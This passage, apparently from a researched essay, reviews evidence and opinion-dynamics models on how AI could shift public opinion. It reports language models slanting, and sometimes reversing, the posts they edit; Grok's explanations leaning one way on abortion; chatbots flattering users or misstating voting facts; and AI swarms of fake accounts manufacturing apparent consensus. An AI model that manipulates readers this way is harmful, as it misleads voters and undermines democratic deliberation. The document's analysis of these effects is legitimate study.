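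The sceptics seem to have been closer to the truth, at least in the one campaign with published figures. According to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), only 1.7% of the voters the campaign targeted replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 targeted voters, that is 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. A 13-point shift among everyone who replied would change the total by about 0.2 points, but if only the people in long conversations moved that much, the change would be at most 0.04 points. The real figure is probably in between, since the conversations in the experiments typically took only 14 minutes. People who reply to a campaign may also be unusual, for example because they already support the candidate.

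### Is attention the bottleneck?

Tadepalli argues that if AI persuasion worked outside experiments, we should have seen it by now, because every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. Many operations used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli thinks persuasion is unusually easy in experiments because participants have agreed to pay attention and treat the AI as a trustworthy source.

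Simon, who also sees getting attention as the hard part, cites *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), which separates receiving a message from accepting it. The paper estimates that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Persuading 10,000 voters would therefore cost a campaign $480,000 to $750,000 instead of $1 million. That saving is useful, but it wouldn't let a group with no money compete with a rich one.

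Distrust may be an obstacle too. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, expects people to discount what chatbots tell them, as they already do with politicians and news outlets they distrust. An experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) supports him. They had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT, and gave some of them a short warning that the model was biased against their party. The warning made the conversation 28% less persuasive, and those who received it argued back more. If opponents in the second case could achieve a similar reduction with a warning, they would cut the 6.5 points to 4.7 without holding any conversations of their own, though most of the effect would remain.

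The case that attention is the main bottleneck is strong for campaign texts and fake accounts, which have to interrupt people. It is weaker for Velez and colleagues' covert assistant, where low exposure explained about a factor of two in a tenfold difference. But the rest of the difference may also be partly due to attention, because an assistant can't make a long argument about basic income to someone who wants to talk about something else.

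### What the election results can't show

Tadepalli also concludes from the midterm results that AI-generated ads didn't work. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending on these ads, so if the ads had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This doesn't show that the ads failed, because nobody knows how Republicans would have done without them. Suppose the ads added 1 point to their result and unexpectedly high Democratic turnout subtracted 4.5. They would have finished 3.5 points below their polls even though the ads worked. The last polls would also have included any voters the ads had won over by then, so the comparison could detect only a later change.

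Most of the polling error seems to have come from misjudging who would vote. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, found that Democrats beat their final polling averages by an average of 3.5 points, compared with a typical error of 2.8 points since 1998. His own final poll was fairly accurate about vote switching. Among 2024 Trump voters who said they would definitely vote, 9% supported Democrats for the House, compared with 7% in a survey of actual voters.

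The drop from 9% to 7% is consistent with late Republican ads winning back a few voters, but it is within the margin of error. It is therefore weak evidence that the ads worked, just as the polling miss is weak evidence that they failed. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the election experiments, puts the realistic effect of political advertising in general at less than 1 percentage point. Election results usually differ from the polls by almost 3 points, so we couldn't detect an effect that small by comparing the two.

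To isolate the effect of AI, a campaign would have to send its chatbot to randomly chosen voters and compare them with the rest. Detecting an effect of only 0.2 points would take a very large experiment, because even with about 500,000 voters in each group, the margin of error would be about 0.2 points. Researchers would also have to rely on what people told them about their votes, since the ballot is secret. The midterms are good evidence that AI ads didn't produce an obvious landslide for the party that bought most of them, but we can't tell from them whether the ads had a small effect or none.

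### Assistants that people already consult

A good reply to Tadepalli and Simon is that an assistant people already use doesn't have to compete for their attention, because they come to it with questions. About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users, or roughly one adult in five, search for information with them, according to a Pew survey cited in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). One user, Adam Johnson, spent hours going through his West Virginia ballot with ChatGPT, longer than any campaign could expect him to spend on its text messages.

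Political questions are still a small share of what people ask chatbots. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week. About 0.51% were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. Velez and colleagues cite these figures as a reason to expect little persuasion. They add that people who bring up politics are probably the most politically engaged, and therefore the hardest to persuade.

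But the share of conversations that are about an election can be much smaller than the share of people who have one. If users average ten conversations a week, they average 100 in the ten weeks before an election. If 0.51% of those are about the election, that is about one for every two users. At most, then, about half of users would discuss the election. The true share is lower, because a few people like Johnson probably account for many of these conversations. If users ask whom to vote for in 0.01% of conversations, at most 1% of users would ask.

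People also ask more as the vote gets closer. On Election Day, more than 5% of American conversations on Claude's consumer app were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the rate in that earlier week, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where candidates stood, but they were much more likely to ask for help choosing in judicial races and on ballot measures. Voters have few other sources on these contests, and even those who follow politics closely may not know the candidates for county judge. Advice also has little time to fade if someone votes an hour later.

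A slanted assistant could therefore have its largest effect in contests that get little public attention. For example, if 8% of voters asked the same assistant about two unknown candidates for judge, and its slant raised support for one of them by 20 points among those voters, that candidate would gain 1.6 points overall. Nobody has measured such an effect in a real judicial race, but Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test of a slanted assistant on their platform. They paid people to discuss social media and gave some of them an assistant instructed to present it positively rather than evenly. Attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the covert arguments on basic income, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. A slant seems to work much better when it concerns the subject someone is discussing.

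An assistant's answers can be slanted even if the company behind it doesn't intend them to be. When Johnson asked about immigration, ChatGPT told him that one Senate candidate had published less detail on the subject, and it avoided guessing her position. The answer was honest, but it left him with more information about her opponent. Campaigns might learn to publish whatever chatbots are most likely to pick up. Assistants can also be wrong. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots got facts about voting wrong and recommended candidates.

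### When opposing slants cancel out

Some slants barely change the overall balance of opinion because they push people in different directions. Johnson called ChatGPT "a people pleaser", and the researcher Rafael Batista told NPR that a chatbot may reinforce the way someone was already leaning. If so, conservatives and liberals would each become more confident in their existing views. This could make people more stubborn, which is the opposite of the worry about fast opinion change.

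The effects of two rival campaigns can also cancel out, but only if both campaigns reach the same kinds of voters with about equal success. In a presidential election both sides can afford good chatbots, but in a judicial election perhaps only one side can afford a campaign. A campaign can also gain an advantage by saving its best argument for the evening before the vote, when its opponents have no time to reply.

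A slant in an assistant that millions of people use is harder to answer, because opponents can't join a private conversation and may not know there is anything to answer. Competition between assistants helps if their slants differ. Suppose half of all adults use one of two assistants, and the larger one, with 60% of the users, raises its users' support for a proposal by 1 point. If the smaller one is neutral, support among all adults rises by 0.3 points. If it lowers its users' support by 1 point, the overall rise is only 0.1 points. If both raise support by 1 point, perhaps because their makers trained them on similar material, the overall rise is 0.5 points, and users can't avoid the slant by switching assistants.

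A half-point shift would rarely decide an election. Even in Quebec's 1995 referendum, where 49.4% voted to leave Canada, it would have brought the Yes side only to 49.9%. But the results of Velez and colleagues' experiment are also consistent with an effect as large as about 1.9 points, which would have been enough for Yes to win.

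## What do models predict when AI stands between people who influence one another?

The estimates for whole electorates left out friends who hear an argument second-hand. They also left out the use of AI to polish or explain the messages people send one another, where nobody is trying to persuade anyone. If the AI slants those messages slightly, the slant could build up as people respond to each other. Nobody has run an experiment on this across a whole society, so researchers study it with opinion dynamics models, which describe mathematically how people's opinions change as they influence one another.

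### From averaging to stubbornness

In the DeGroot model, one of the simplest, people repeatedly average their opinions. Each person divides a total weight of 1 between herself and the people she listens to, and at each step

new opinion = sum of (weight on each person × that person's current opinion)

Suppose Anna rates a proposal at 20 out of 100 and her brother rates it at 80. Anna gives her own opinion a weight of 0.8 and his 0.2, while he gives his own 0.6 and hers 0.4. After one step she is at 32 and he is at 56. The gap falls from 60 to 24, then to 9.6, and they end up agreeing at 40. This is closer to Anna's starting point because he listens to her more than she listens to him.

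A connected group in the DeGroot model almost always ends in complete agreement, which doesn't look much like an electorate. Friedkin and Johnsen therefore added stubbornness in 1990:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × weighted average of current opinions

Here λ is a person's stubbornness. (Some texts, including *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017), instead use λ for a person's openness to others.) If λ is 0, this is the DeGroot model again. If Anna and her brother both have a λ of 0.5, she settles at 27.5 and he settles at 65, and they stay 37.5 points apart however long they talk.

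Inertia works differently. Write x for everyone's current opinions and G(x) for the opinions they would hold after one step. An equilibrium is a state in which nothing changes any more, so G(x) = x. Now suppose that people have inertia and move only a fraction a of the way at each step:

new opinions = (1 − a)x + aG(x)

In an equilibrium of this slower model, x = (1 − a)x + aG(x). Subtracting (1 − a)x from both sides and dividing by a gives x = G(x), the condition we started with. So inertia doesn't move the equilibria, but a higher λ does, because it changes G. If there is only one equilibrium, as in the Friedkin-Johnsen model when everyone is at least a little stubborn, inertia can protect people only through what happens during the delay.

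### An invisible neighbour

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis and colleagues add an AI system to the Friedkin-Johnsen model. People no longer see each other's opinions directly. They see a version that the AI has rewritten:

perceived opinion = m × actual opinion + (1 − m) × ν

The Greek letter ν (nu) stands for the opinion that the AI treats as neutral and leaves unchanged, and m is the share of the writer's own opinion that the AI preserves. Suppose people's original opinions average 50, ν is 80 and m is 0.8. A post by someone at 50 reads as if its writer were at 56 (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 80), and this 6-point difference is the AI's one-off bias.

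Readers move towards what they see, and then write their own posts from a slightly higher opinion, which the AI raises again. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who influences everyone and never changes position. If λ is 0.3, each step gives a weight of 0.3 to people's original opinions, 0.14 to the AI's 80 and 0.56 to other people's current opinions. The average rises from 50 to 54.2, 56.6 and 57.9, and finally settles at about 59.5. In the long run other people only pass on the first two influences, so the final average is a weighted average of 50 and 80:

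(0.3 × 50 + 0.14 × 80) / (0.3 + 0.14) ≈ 59.5

The 6-point bias has become a shift of about 9.5 points (0.06 and 0.095 on the paper's own scale from 0 to 1). In general,

final shift = one-off bias × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

The table keeps the AI the same and changes only how stubborn people are.

| Stubbornness (λ) | One-off bias multiplied by | Final shift (points) | Distance to equilibrium left after each step |
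|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 30.0 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 1.59 | 9.5 | 56% |
| 0.6 | 0.59 | 3.5 | 32% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.7 | 8% |

The network enlarges the AI's bias only if m(1 − λ) is greater than λ, which here means a λ below about 0.44. If people are more stubborn than that, the network shrinks the bias. The opinions of people with no stubbornness end up at 80, however slightly the AI changes what they write. If 99% of each writer's opinion survived the rewriting, getting halfway there would take about 69 steps.

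The AI also makes opinions settle faster. With a λ of 0.3, 56% of the distance to equilibrium is left after each step with the AI, compared with 70% without it, because people are partly following a fixed target instead of one another's moving opinions. Giving people more inertia can offset this speed-up, but it only delays the shift in opinion. If they move only a tenth as far at each step, the average has risen by 3.5 points after ten steps, instead of almost the full 9.5. The delay helps if the vote is that week, or if somebody discovers the slant and removes it, but after 100 steps the average has still risen by 9.4 points.

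The formula depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that everyone is equally stubborn and that the AI rewrites every message in the same way. It also assumes that each person influences others, in total, as much as they influence her, which is true of friends who give each other equal weight but not of a celebrity with ten million followers. Finally, it assumes that every account belongs to a real person with a real opinion, so it doesn't cover fake accounts.

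The most important unknown is λ. In the American panels, most people drifted back to settled views, which suggests that λ is high for familiar political questions. If so, the AI's slant would usually shrink as it passed through the network. It could still grow on questions that people have hardly thought about, such as an obscure ballot measure.

### Do AI systems slant what they edit?

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested this with nine language models and 13 contested topics. They asked the models to turn human-written arguments into social media posts and to improve old Twitter posts, while keeping the writer's voice and meaning. Five automatic classifiers scored how strongly each text supported or opposed its topic before and after the model changed it.

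All nine models introduced slants. When Google's Gemma 3 12B improved Twitter posts, it made them more favourable on five of six topics and less favourable on atheism. The five included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so this wasn't simply a left-wing or right-wing slant. Part of the effect may be that the model made posts sound more positive.

These results exclude edits that reversed the writer's position, because few people would publish them. The classifiers labeled 61% of Gemma's edits of anti-feminist posts as supporting feminism, while fewer than 1% of its edits went the other way. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 19% and 1%. In one case, a small Llama model turned a post containing the hashtag "AbortionIsMurder" into a pro-choice one. The classifiers labeled only about 82% of the original posts on feminism correctly, though, so some of the apparent reversals may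 be labeling errors.

The models' stated opinions were only moderately correlated with how they edited posts (0.41), so asking a model for its opinion isn't a reliable way to find out how it edits. On atheism, the models expressed favourable opinions but tended to edit posts in the opposite direction.

The researchers then put Gemma's measured slants into a simulation of a real Twitter network with about 81,000 users and 1.8 million follower links. Without AI, the users' average opinion stayed against abortion, but it became more favourable as more of them let the AI edit their posts. When 60% did so, the long-run average shifted by up to 8.9 times the AI's one-off bias. The effect was largest when opinion was almost evenly split and the AI favoured the smaller side, which is also when a small shift is most likely to decide a vote.

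In the simple formula, the multiplier can't exceed (1 − λ)/λ, so a multiplier of 8.9 would require a λ of about 0.1. The formula doesn't strictly apply to an uneven network, but the 8.9 figure probably describes people who hardly hold on to their original opinions. It is also a ratio, so it doesn't measure how far opinion moved. At that ratio, a one-off bias of half a point would become about 4.5 points.

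A single number may also be too simple a measure of stubbornness. In another version of the simulation, people became less stubborn when those around them disagreed with their original opinion. The more strongly they reacted this way, the less the average opinion shifted in the AI's direction, although we would expect the opposite from the simple formula.

### One sentence in X's instructions

AI can also change how people understand a post after someone has written it. On X, formerly Twitter, users can click "Explain this post" and get three short points of context from the chatbot Grok. X publishes the instructions it gives Grok for this feature, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could reproduce it. They asked for explanations of 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, five times each, and had another AI model classify the 1,170 resulting claims.

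For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most claims supported the position and only 4% opposed it. After allowing for repeated claims about the same post, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (95% credible interval 9 to 38).

They then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. Only one clearly affected this gap. It asked for truthful insights and included the words "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". Including it widened the gap by about 20 points, and without it they could no longer detect a bias. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, so whoever wrote it may not have intended this effect, but a company that wanted to slant its explanations could apparently do so by adding a sentence.

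The audit covered one topic and posts from 2016, and it measured what Grok wrote, not what readers came to believe. The editing tests and the Twitter simulation didn't involve human participants either. So we have good evidence that AI systems can slant messages between people, but we don't know how many writers accept the edits or how much readers respond. In 2026, LinkedIn dropped its post-improvement tool after offering it for more than two years.

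Different AI systems may also push opinion in different directions. Gemma's edits made posts about abortion more favourable to it, while Grok's explanations leaned pro-life. In the model, someone who encountered both equally would have an invisible neighbour whose opinion lay somewhere between the two.

### When people ignore distant opinions

In the models described so far, people listen to the same neighbours however much they disagree. Bounded confidence models assume instead that people ignore opinions too far from their own. In the best-known one, by Hegselmann and Krause, each person moves at every step to the average of all opinions within a fixed distance of hers, including her own. Everyone ends up agreeing if that distance is large, but if it is small, the population splits into groups that no longer influence each other.

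Inertia can affect where people end up in this model, because there are many possible equilibria. Suppose that ten people are at 10, Ben is at 25 and Carla is at 35, and that everyone ignores opinions more than 15 points away. Ben hears everybody, so he moves to about 13. Carla hears only Ben and herself, so she moves to 30. She is now almost 17 points from Ben, so she no longer hears anyone else and stays at 30. If everyone moves only half as far at each step, Ben goes to about 19 and Carla to 32.5. They can still hear each other, and after two more steps Carla is close enough to hear the other ten as well. All twelve eventually agree at about 13.

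Both outcomes are equilibria at either speed, so the earlier derivation still holds. But slow change gives Carla time to follow. This is a better argument for slowness than the one from the Friedkin-Johnsen model, at least if we want people to stay in contact with one another. Staying in contact doesn't make them right, though, since Carla may have had the better opinion.

*Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles* (Rodrigo, 2025) adds an AI "oracle" that tells people the community's average opinion. It simulates 500 people with random opinions between 0 and 1 on a question whose true answer is 0.8. When nobody had any evidence about the truth but everybody gave the oracle at least a little weight, they all converged on a wrong answer of about 0.5, just because the oracle repeated their own opinions back to them. If people ignored the oracle whenever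 it was too far from their own view, groups with different opinions usually remained.

When everyone had some evidence, the oracle often slowed people's progress towards the truth, although Rodrigo had expected it to help them get there faster. In one simulation, people gave the evidence a weight of 0.01 and the oracle a weight of 0.32, so their opinions first gathered around the oracle's average and then moved slowly together towards the truth, 0.8. By his equations, the remaining distance to the truth halves about every 69 steps without the oracle and about every 134 steps with it.

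The oracle was more useful when only some people had evidence. Without the oracle, people who strongly trusted their evidence moved to the truth so fast that they left everyone else behind, much as Ben left Carla. An oracle that everyone consulted kept the groups connected. The whole population could then reach the truth even if only 5% of people had evidence, provided everyone gave the oracle enough weight. An oracle that averaged everyone's opinions worked about as well as one that averaged only the opinions of people with evidence.

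Rodrigo's oracle has no opinion of its own and shifts as people's opinions shift, while the AI in the model by Tsirtsis and colleagues always pulls people towards the same opinion. Real chatbots are probably somewhere in between, since they learn from what people write but their makers also train them to answer in particular ways.

### Simulated people who talk to chatbots

Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, had language models play the people, rather than using equations that reduce a discussion to a few numbers. The study simulated 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements, including one on whether parents should have the right to genetically modify their unborn children. The simulated people gave a first answer, then in each of seven rounds rated the statement from 1 to 5 and briefly gave their reasons. They remembered their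 last four exchanges with other people or with an AI assistant.

The researchers told the assistant to agree with the user, disagree or stay neutral, and varied what it knew about the user. They then compared the groups' final ratings with those of groups without an assistant. In mixed groups, the ratings differed by 0.069 with a neutral assistant that knew nothing about the user. They differed by 0.123 with an assistant that disagreed, and by 0.211 if it also had a profile of the user, with details such as religion. The ratings ran from 1 to 5, so these differences equal about 2, 3 and 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

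The profile seems to make the assistant more influential, which is surprising because personal information added less than half a point in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with real people. A language model playing a religious conservative may react more predictably to an argument aimed at religious conservatives than a real religious conservative would. In *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) warn that language models can understate how much people within a group differ and often exaggerate the effects found in human experiments.

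A neutral assistant had a larger effect in groups of similar people, 0.123 compared with 0.069. Grisold and Schneider suggest that people in such groups push one another towards extremes and that the assistant pulls them back. This is plausible, but their measure doesn't distinguish a shift towards an extreme from a shift away from it. It also counts random differences as influence. Two sets of discussions without any assistant would rarely have the same average, and the groups of similar people were smaller, which may have made their averages noisier. Grisold and Schneider offer their results as hypotheses to test on people.

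### How well do the models fit real people?

The Friedkin-Johnsen model has the best experimental record of the models described here. Researchers have tested it on small and medium-sized groups, and *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites Friedkin and Bullo's view that no other model of this kind has been through such a sustained series of human experiments. This is a reason to take stubbornness seriously, but the experiments involved groups of people discussing a question together, which is very different from millions of people reading posts that software has chosen for them.

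Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026), in *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, tried to predict the opinions of whole populations. They took four models, including the Hegselmann-Krause model but not the Friedkin-Johnsen one, and fitted them to early waves of the European Social Survey, a large survey usually repeated every two years. They then gave each model one wave and had it predict the next. As a comparison, they used the simplest possible forecast, that nothing would change:

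score = 1 − (model's error / error of the no-change forecast)

A perfect model scores 1. If the no-change forecast is off by 4 and the model is off by 5, the model scores −0.25, which means it predicts worse than assuming no change. All four models failed to predict the later surveys. The researchers found that fitting the models to the early waves made most of them "freeze", or copy the previous survey. For example, the Hegselmann-Krause model can freeze when the largest difference in opinion at which people still listen to each other is set close to zero.

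The no-change forecast is hard to beat when opinion barely changes. Moor-Smith and Carpentras showed this with artificial data, where the forecast sometimes did better than the model that had produced the data, because of that model's own randomness. But this does little to explain the Hegselmann-Krause model's failure, since that model has very little randomness and beat the no-change forecast on artificial data with hardly any opinion change. The failure also doesn't show that people never influence one another. Opinions in a Friedkin-Johnsen population that had already reached equilibrium would stay the same too, which would fit the American panels.

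Better tests would need data on the same people over time, including whom they listen to. Starnini and colleagues describe the existing data as sparse compared with the number of models. Because human data are expensive, *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to simulate people instead. The simulated people typically reached a consensus, which real electorates rarely do. If their opinions change more easily than those of real people, such simulations will tend to overstate how far AI can move a population.

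### How long is a step?

None of these models defines how long a step lasts. With a λ of 0.3, the AI in the earlier example completes half of its shift in about 1.2 steps. That is about 29 hours if a step is a day, or about 14 months if a step is a year, which gives a parliament time to notice.

Researchers usually choose the time step for convenience. Starnini and colleagues explain that in models where people update one at a time, a unit of time is normally the time it takes for each person to get, on average, one chance to update. They add that results can depend on whether people update one at a time or all at once. For Moor-Smith and Carpentras, one Hegselmann-Krause step was the gap between two surveys, while for Grisold and Schneider a round was a single exchange of views. *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments* (2022) ran its model for 10,000 steps and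 discarded the first 2,500 so that opinions could settle. Discarding those steps is reasonable for studying where opinions end up, but it removes the part of the run in which a rapid change would appear.

Inertia has the same problem. Having people move only a tenth as far at each step gives much the same results as making each step ten times as long, so the researcher's choice of step length largely determines how fast opinion changes. We can therefore use these models to help work out whether an AI's slant would grow or shrink, but not whether the change would take a week or a decade.

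To measure both, a platform could give an AI editing tool to randomly chosen communities that have little contact with the rest, then survey everyone each month. How fast the two groups drifted apart would show how long a step lasts, and where they stopped would help show how stubborn people are.

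## Can AI shift a population by changing what people think others believe?

A population can change what it says and does while everyone's private opinion stays the same, whereas in the models of AI-mediated communication, people change what they think. Beliefs about what others think can change quickly, as in the office where 60 of 100 people wanted to move, because nobody has to change their own view. An AI system that can imitate a crowd might therefore change the opinions people express much faster than it could persuade anyone.

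### Hidden opinions

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used the gap between private and public opinion to explain why revolutions surprise almost everybody. A CIA study in September 1977 found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, 16 months before he went into exile. In the spring of 1978, even Khomeini, the cleric who led the revolution, privately expected the Shah to survive. Kuran argues that many people disliked the government but pretended to support it, which he calls preference falsification.

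In his model, people choose a side in public by weighing how others will treat them against the discomfort of pretending. In a simple version, the social reward for taking a side equals the share of people who publicly take it, and being honest is worth c. Someone who privately opposes the government speaks out when

S + c > 1 − S

where S is the share of people she expects to oppose it publicly. If c is 0.6, she speaks out once S passes 20%. A more timid opponent, with a c of 0.2, waits until S passes 40%. A sincere supporter of the government with a c of 0.6 changes sides in public only when S passes 80%. If most people are private opponents, a government can look secure for years and then lose most of its visible support after a small rise in S.

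The communist governments of Eastern Europe collapsed just as unexpectedly in 1989, and Kuran later explained their fall in the same way. In the East German city of Leipzig, people demonstrated on thirteen consecutive Mondays. The political scientist Lohmann puts the largest crowd, on 6 November, at over 300,000. The Berlin Wall opened three days later. According to *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, no group had organised the famous gathering on 9 October. *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* argues that the marches revealed hidden information about the regime to the public, and that they slowly died out once they revealed less. A march reveals most when it is larger than people expected and includes moderates, since everyone already knows what the radicals think.

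However, on 9 October the government did not try to crack down, so later marchers may have joined mainly because protest had become safer. Kuran's theory is also hard to test, because East Germans had good reasons in 1988 not to tell a pollster what they really thought.

People can also go on hiding their opinions. The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described a "spiral of silence", in which people who think they are in the minority keep quiet, making their side look smaller and silencing more of them. Suppose 60 members of a town's online forum support a new bus lane, 40 oppose it, and all of them say so. Someone adds 40 fake opponents, so the forum shows 60 in favour and 80 against. Half of the supporters stop posting. After moderators delete the fake accounts, the forum shows 30 in favour and 40 against, so the bus lane still looks unpopular.

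Noelle-Neumann developed her spiral of silence theory from research on the 1965 West German election. The two main parties stayed level for months while expectations about the winner steadily changed, and in the final days 3% to 4% of voters moved towards the expected winner. But those voters may have had other reasons for switching, and researchers dispute whether people keep quiet because they fear isolation.

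### Copying people who seem to know

People may also copy a crowd because they think its members know something they don't. Suppose voters take turns publicly endorsing Smith or Jones for county judge. Each voter has a private hint about which candidate is better, and each hint has a two-thirds chance of being right. A voter whose evidence is evenly balanced follows her own hint.

The first two voters endorse Smith. Each endorsement doubles the odds that Smith is better, bringing them to 4 to 1. The third voter's hint favours Jones, which halves the odds to 2 to 1, so she still endorses Smith. Later voters learn nothing from her endorsement, so they also endorse Smith, whatever their own hints. Economists call this an information cascade. If Jones is actually better, the chance that the first two hints both favour Smith is 1/3 × 1/3, or about 11%.

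A thousand endorsements in this cascade contain no more information than the first two. A newspaper report as informative as two hints for Jones would bring the odds back to even. If the next two voters then endorsed Jones, everyone after them would copy those two instead. Unlike Kuran's citizens, these voters believe what they say, but their agreement is just as fragile. Two fake endorsements at the start could also decide what everyone else says, if people believed they were real.

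### One fake account in a crowd of 100

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before she will. His main example is a riot, but he also applies the model to strikes and voting. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 acts alone, the person with threshold 1 follows, and each new participant triggers the next until all 100 have joined.

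If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the thresholds become 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 99. The first person acts, but everyone else is waiting for at least two people to act first, so the process stops.

If one fake account also appears to act, people see two participants, so both people with threshold 2 join. That makes three real participants and one fake, enough for the people with thresholds 3 and 4 to join, and the crowd keeps growing until all 100 have joined. Exposing the fake after those first two had joined would be too late, because the three real participants are enough for the person with threshold 3 to join. The fake account changes what 99 people do without changing their opinion of the cause.

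The example assumes that everyone can see everyone else, that people count the fake as real, and that nobody drops out or changes their threshold. It also requires almost no gaps between people's thresholds. If the people with thresholds 3 and 4 were away, the fake would bring in only two people.

Real crowds rarely meet these conditions. When Granovetter's colleagues simulated people who paid more attention to their friends than to strangers, the original crowd of 100, with no gap in its thresholds, usually ended with one participant. Gaps can arise by chance. In a random group of 100 people from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, there is a 51% chance that at most one person acts, because no one has a threshold of 0 or no one has a threshold of 1.

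A manipulator can't easily tell which crowd would act if one fake account were added. But if fake accounts are cheap, the manipulator can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 65%.

### How large does a minority have to be?

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues looked for a tipping point in groups of real people. A tipping point is a share of adopters beyond which a change spreads by itself. They recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, people met a random partner from their group and both typed a name for a face in a picture. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each group quickly settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who kept using a different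 one.

In five groups, the confederates made up 21% or less of the members, and by the last round an average of 6% of the other members used the new name. In the other five, they made up 25% to 31%, and at least 72% of the other members switched. One of these successful minorities was only one person larger than its unsuccessful counterpart.

Centola and colleagues stress that 25% isn't a universal figure. In their model, the tipping point is lower if people remember only their last few interactions, and slightly higher if they are attached to the old convention. Nobody in the experiment had a reason to care what the face was called, and the best name was the one that others used. Most people don't choose their views on abortion just to match other people's. Their sense of what they can safely say about abortion in public is more like a convention, so fake accounts might change it more easily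 than the views themselves.

To make up a quarter of the accounts, a manipulator would need 20 fakes in a forum with 60 regular members, but 10 million on a platform with 30 million regular users. Small communities therefore seem much easier to tip than whole countries, unless the fakes post far more often than real people do.

### Simulated crowds

In the simulation by He and colleagues, five or 20 AI agents arguing against abortion among 200 simulated people also had no detectable effect. An effect appeared with 40 agents, a sixth of all accounts, and grew with 80 and 160. How often the agents posted mattered too, since 80 agents had almost no effect when they posted only every eighth round.

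The visibility of AI agents may matter more than their number. In a separate test with 50 simulated people, a single agent raised the share who opposed abortion from about 10% to 43% when everyone could see its posts. A manipulator might therefore need one account that everybody reads rather than many accounts, but would still have to attract that audience.

He and colleagues also withdrew the 80 agents before the 50 rounds ended. When the agents left after ten rounds, the share against abortion ended only 1 point higher than it would have been without them. When they left after 30 rounds, it ended 5.5 points higher. They describe this second result as equivalent to keeping the agents for all 50 rounds, which seems inconsistent with the 12.5 points they report for a full run on the same topic. Some of the shift may last after the agents leave, but we can't tell how much.

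*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) examines whether simulated people who are persuaded go on to persuade others. It reports 4,400 simulations, each with 18 to 42 AI agents discussing a policy for ten rounds. A lone persuader generally pulled the others towards its side. When two persuaders argued opposite sides, average opinion ended close to the language model's answer when researchers asked it about the policy without any discussion.

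In these contests, agents saw about 50 posts from each persuader. Seeing the posts from the persuader arguing against the policy was associated with a total shift of 22 to 32 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Seeing the same persuader's arguments passed on by other agents was associated with a further shift of only about 1.5 to 5 points. With only one persuader, the number of posts an agent saw had no consistent relationship with how far its opinion moved. The evidence for cascades is therefore weaker than the title suggests.

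Results from simulated people are not evidence about real people. He and colleagues based their simulated people on the posting histories of Reddit users, but didn't test whether those users would respond to AI agents in the same way. The other study made no comparison with human persuasion. Its agents drifted back to the language model's default opinion, which is probably evidence about the model rather than about voters.

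The agents in both simulations also posted arguments, so we can't separate the effect of a good argument from the effect of an apparent crowd. An experiment with people could separate them by showing everyone the same arguments, posted by three accounts for some participants and by 30 for others. The researchers would then ask participants what they think and what they believe others think.

### Manufactured consensus

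Baronchelli, who worked on both the naming experiment and the paper about AI swarms, argues in *When consensus becomes cheap* that a fake crowd, unlike a false story, changes what people believe about one another rather than what they believe about the world. Creating the appearance of wide support used to take an organisation, many helpers and a lot of time. If AI accounts can convincingly support, criticise and answer one another, small groups could create that appearance too, and powerful groups could do so all the time.

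Schroeder and colleagues describe how this might work. Older networks of fake accounts tended to post similar messages at similar times, so platforms could detect them. In an AI swarm, each account would have its own identity, memory and writing style, but all would work towards the same goal. The accounts would adapt to people's reactions and operate across several platforms with little human supervision. They could join communities that normally disagree, to make a proposal seem to have support on all sides. Such support would be especially convincing for the same reason that moderates mattered in Leipzig.

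A swarm could also spread doubt about courts and election officials. This might do more damage than faking majority support for a tax cut, because citizens' ability to restrain a government depends partly on whether they expect one another to defend the rules.

### Have fake crowds reached real people?

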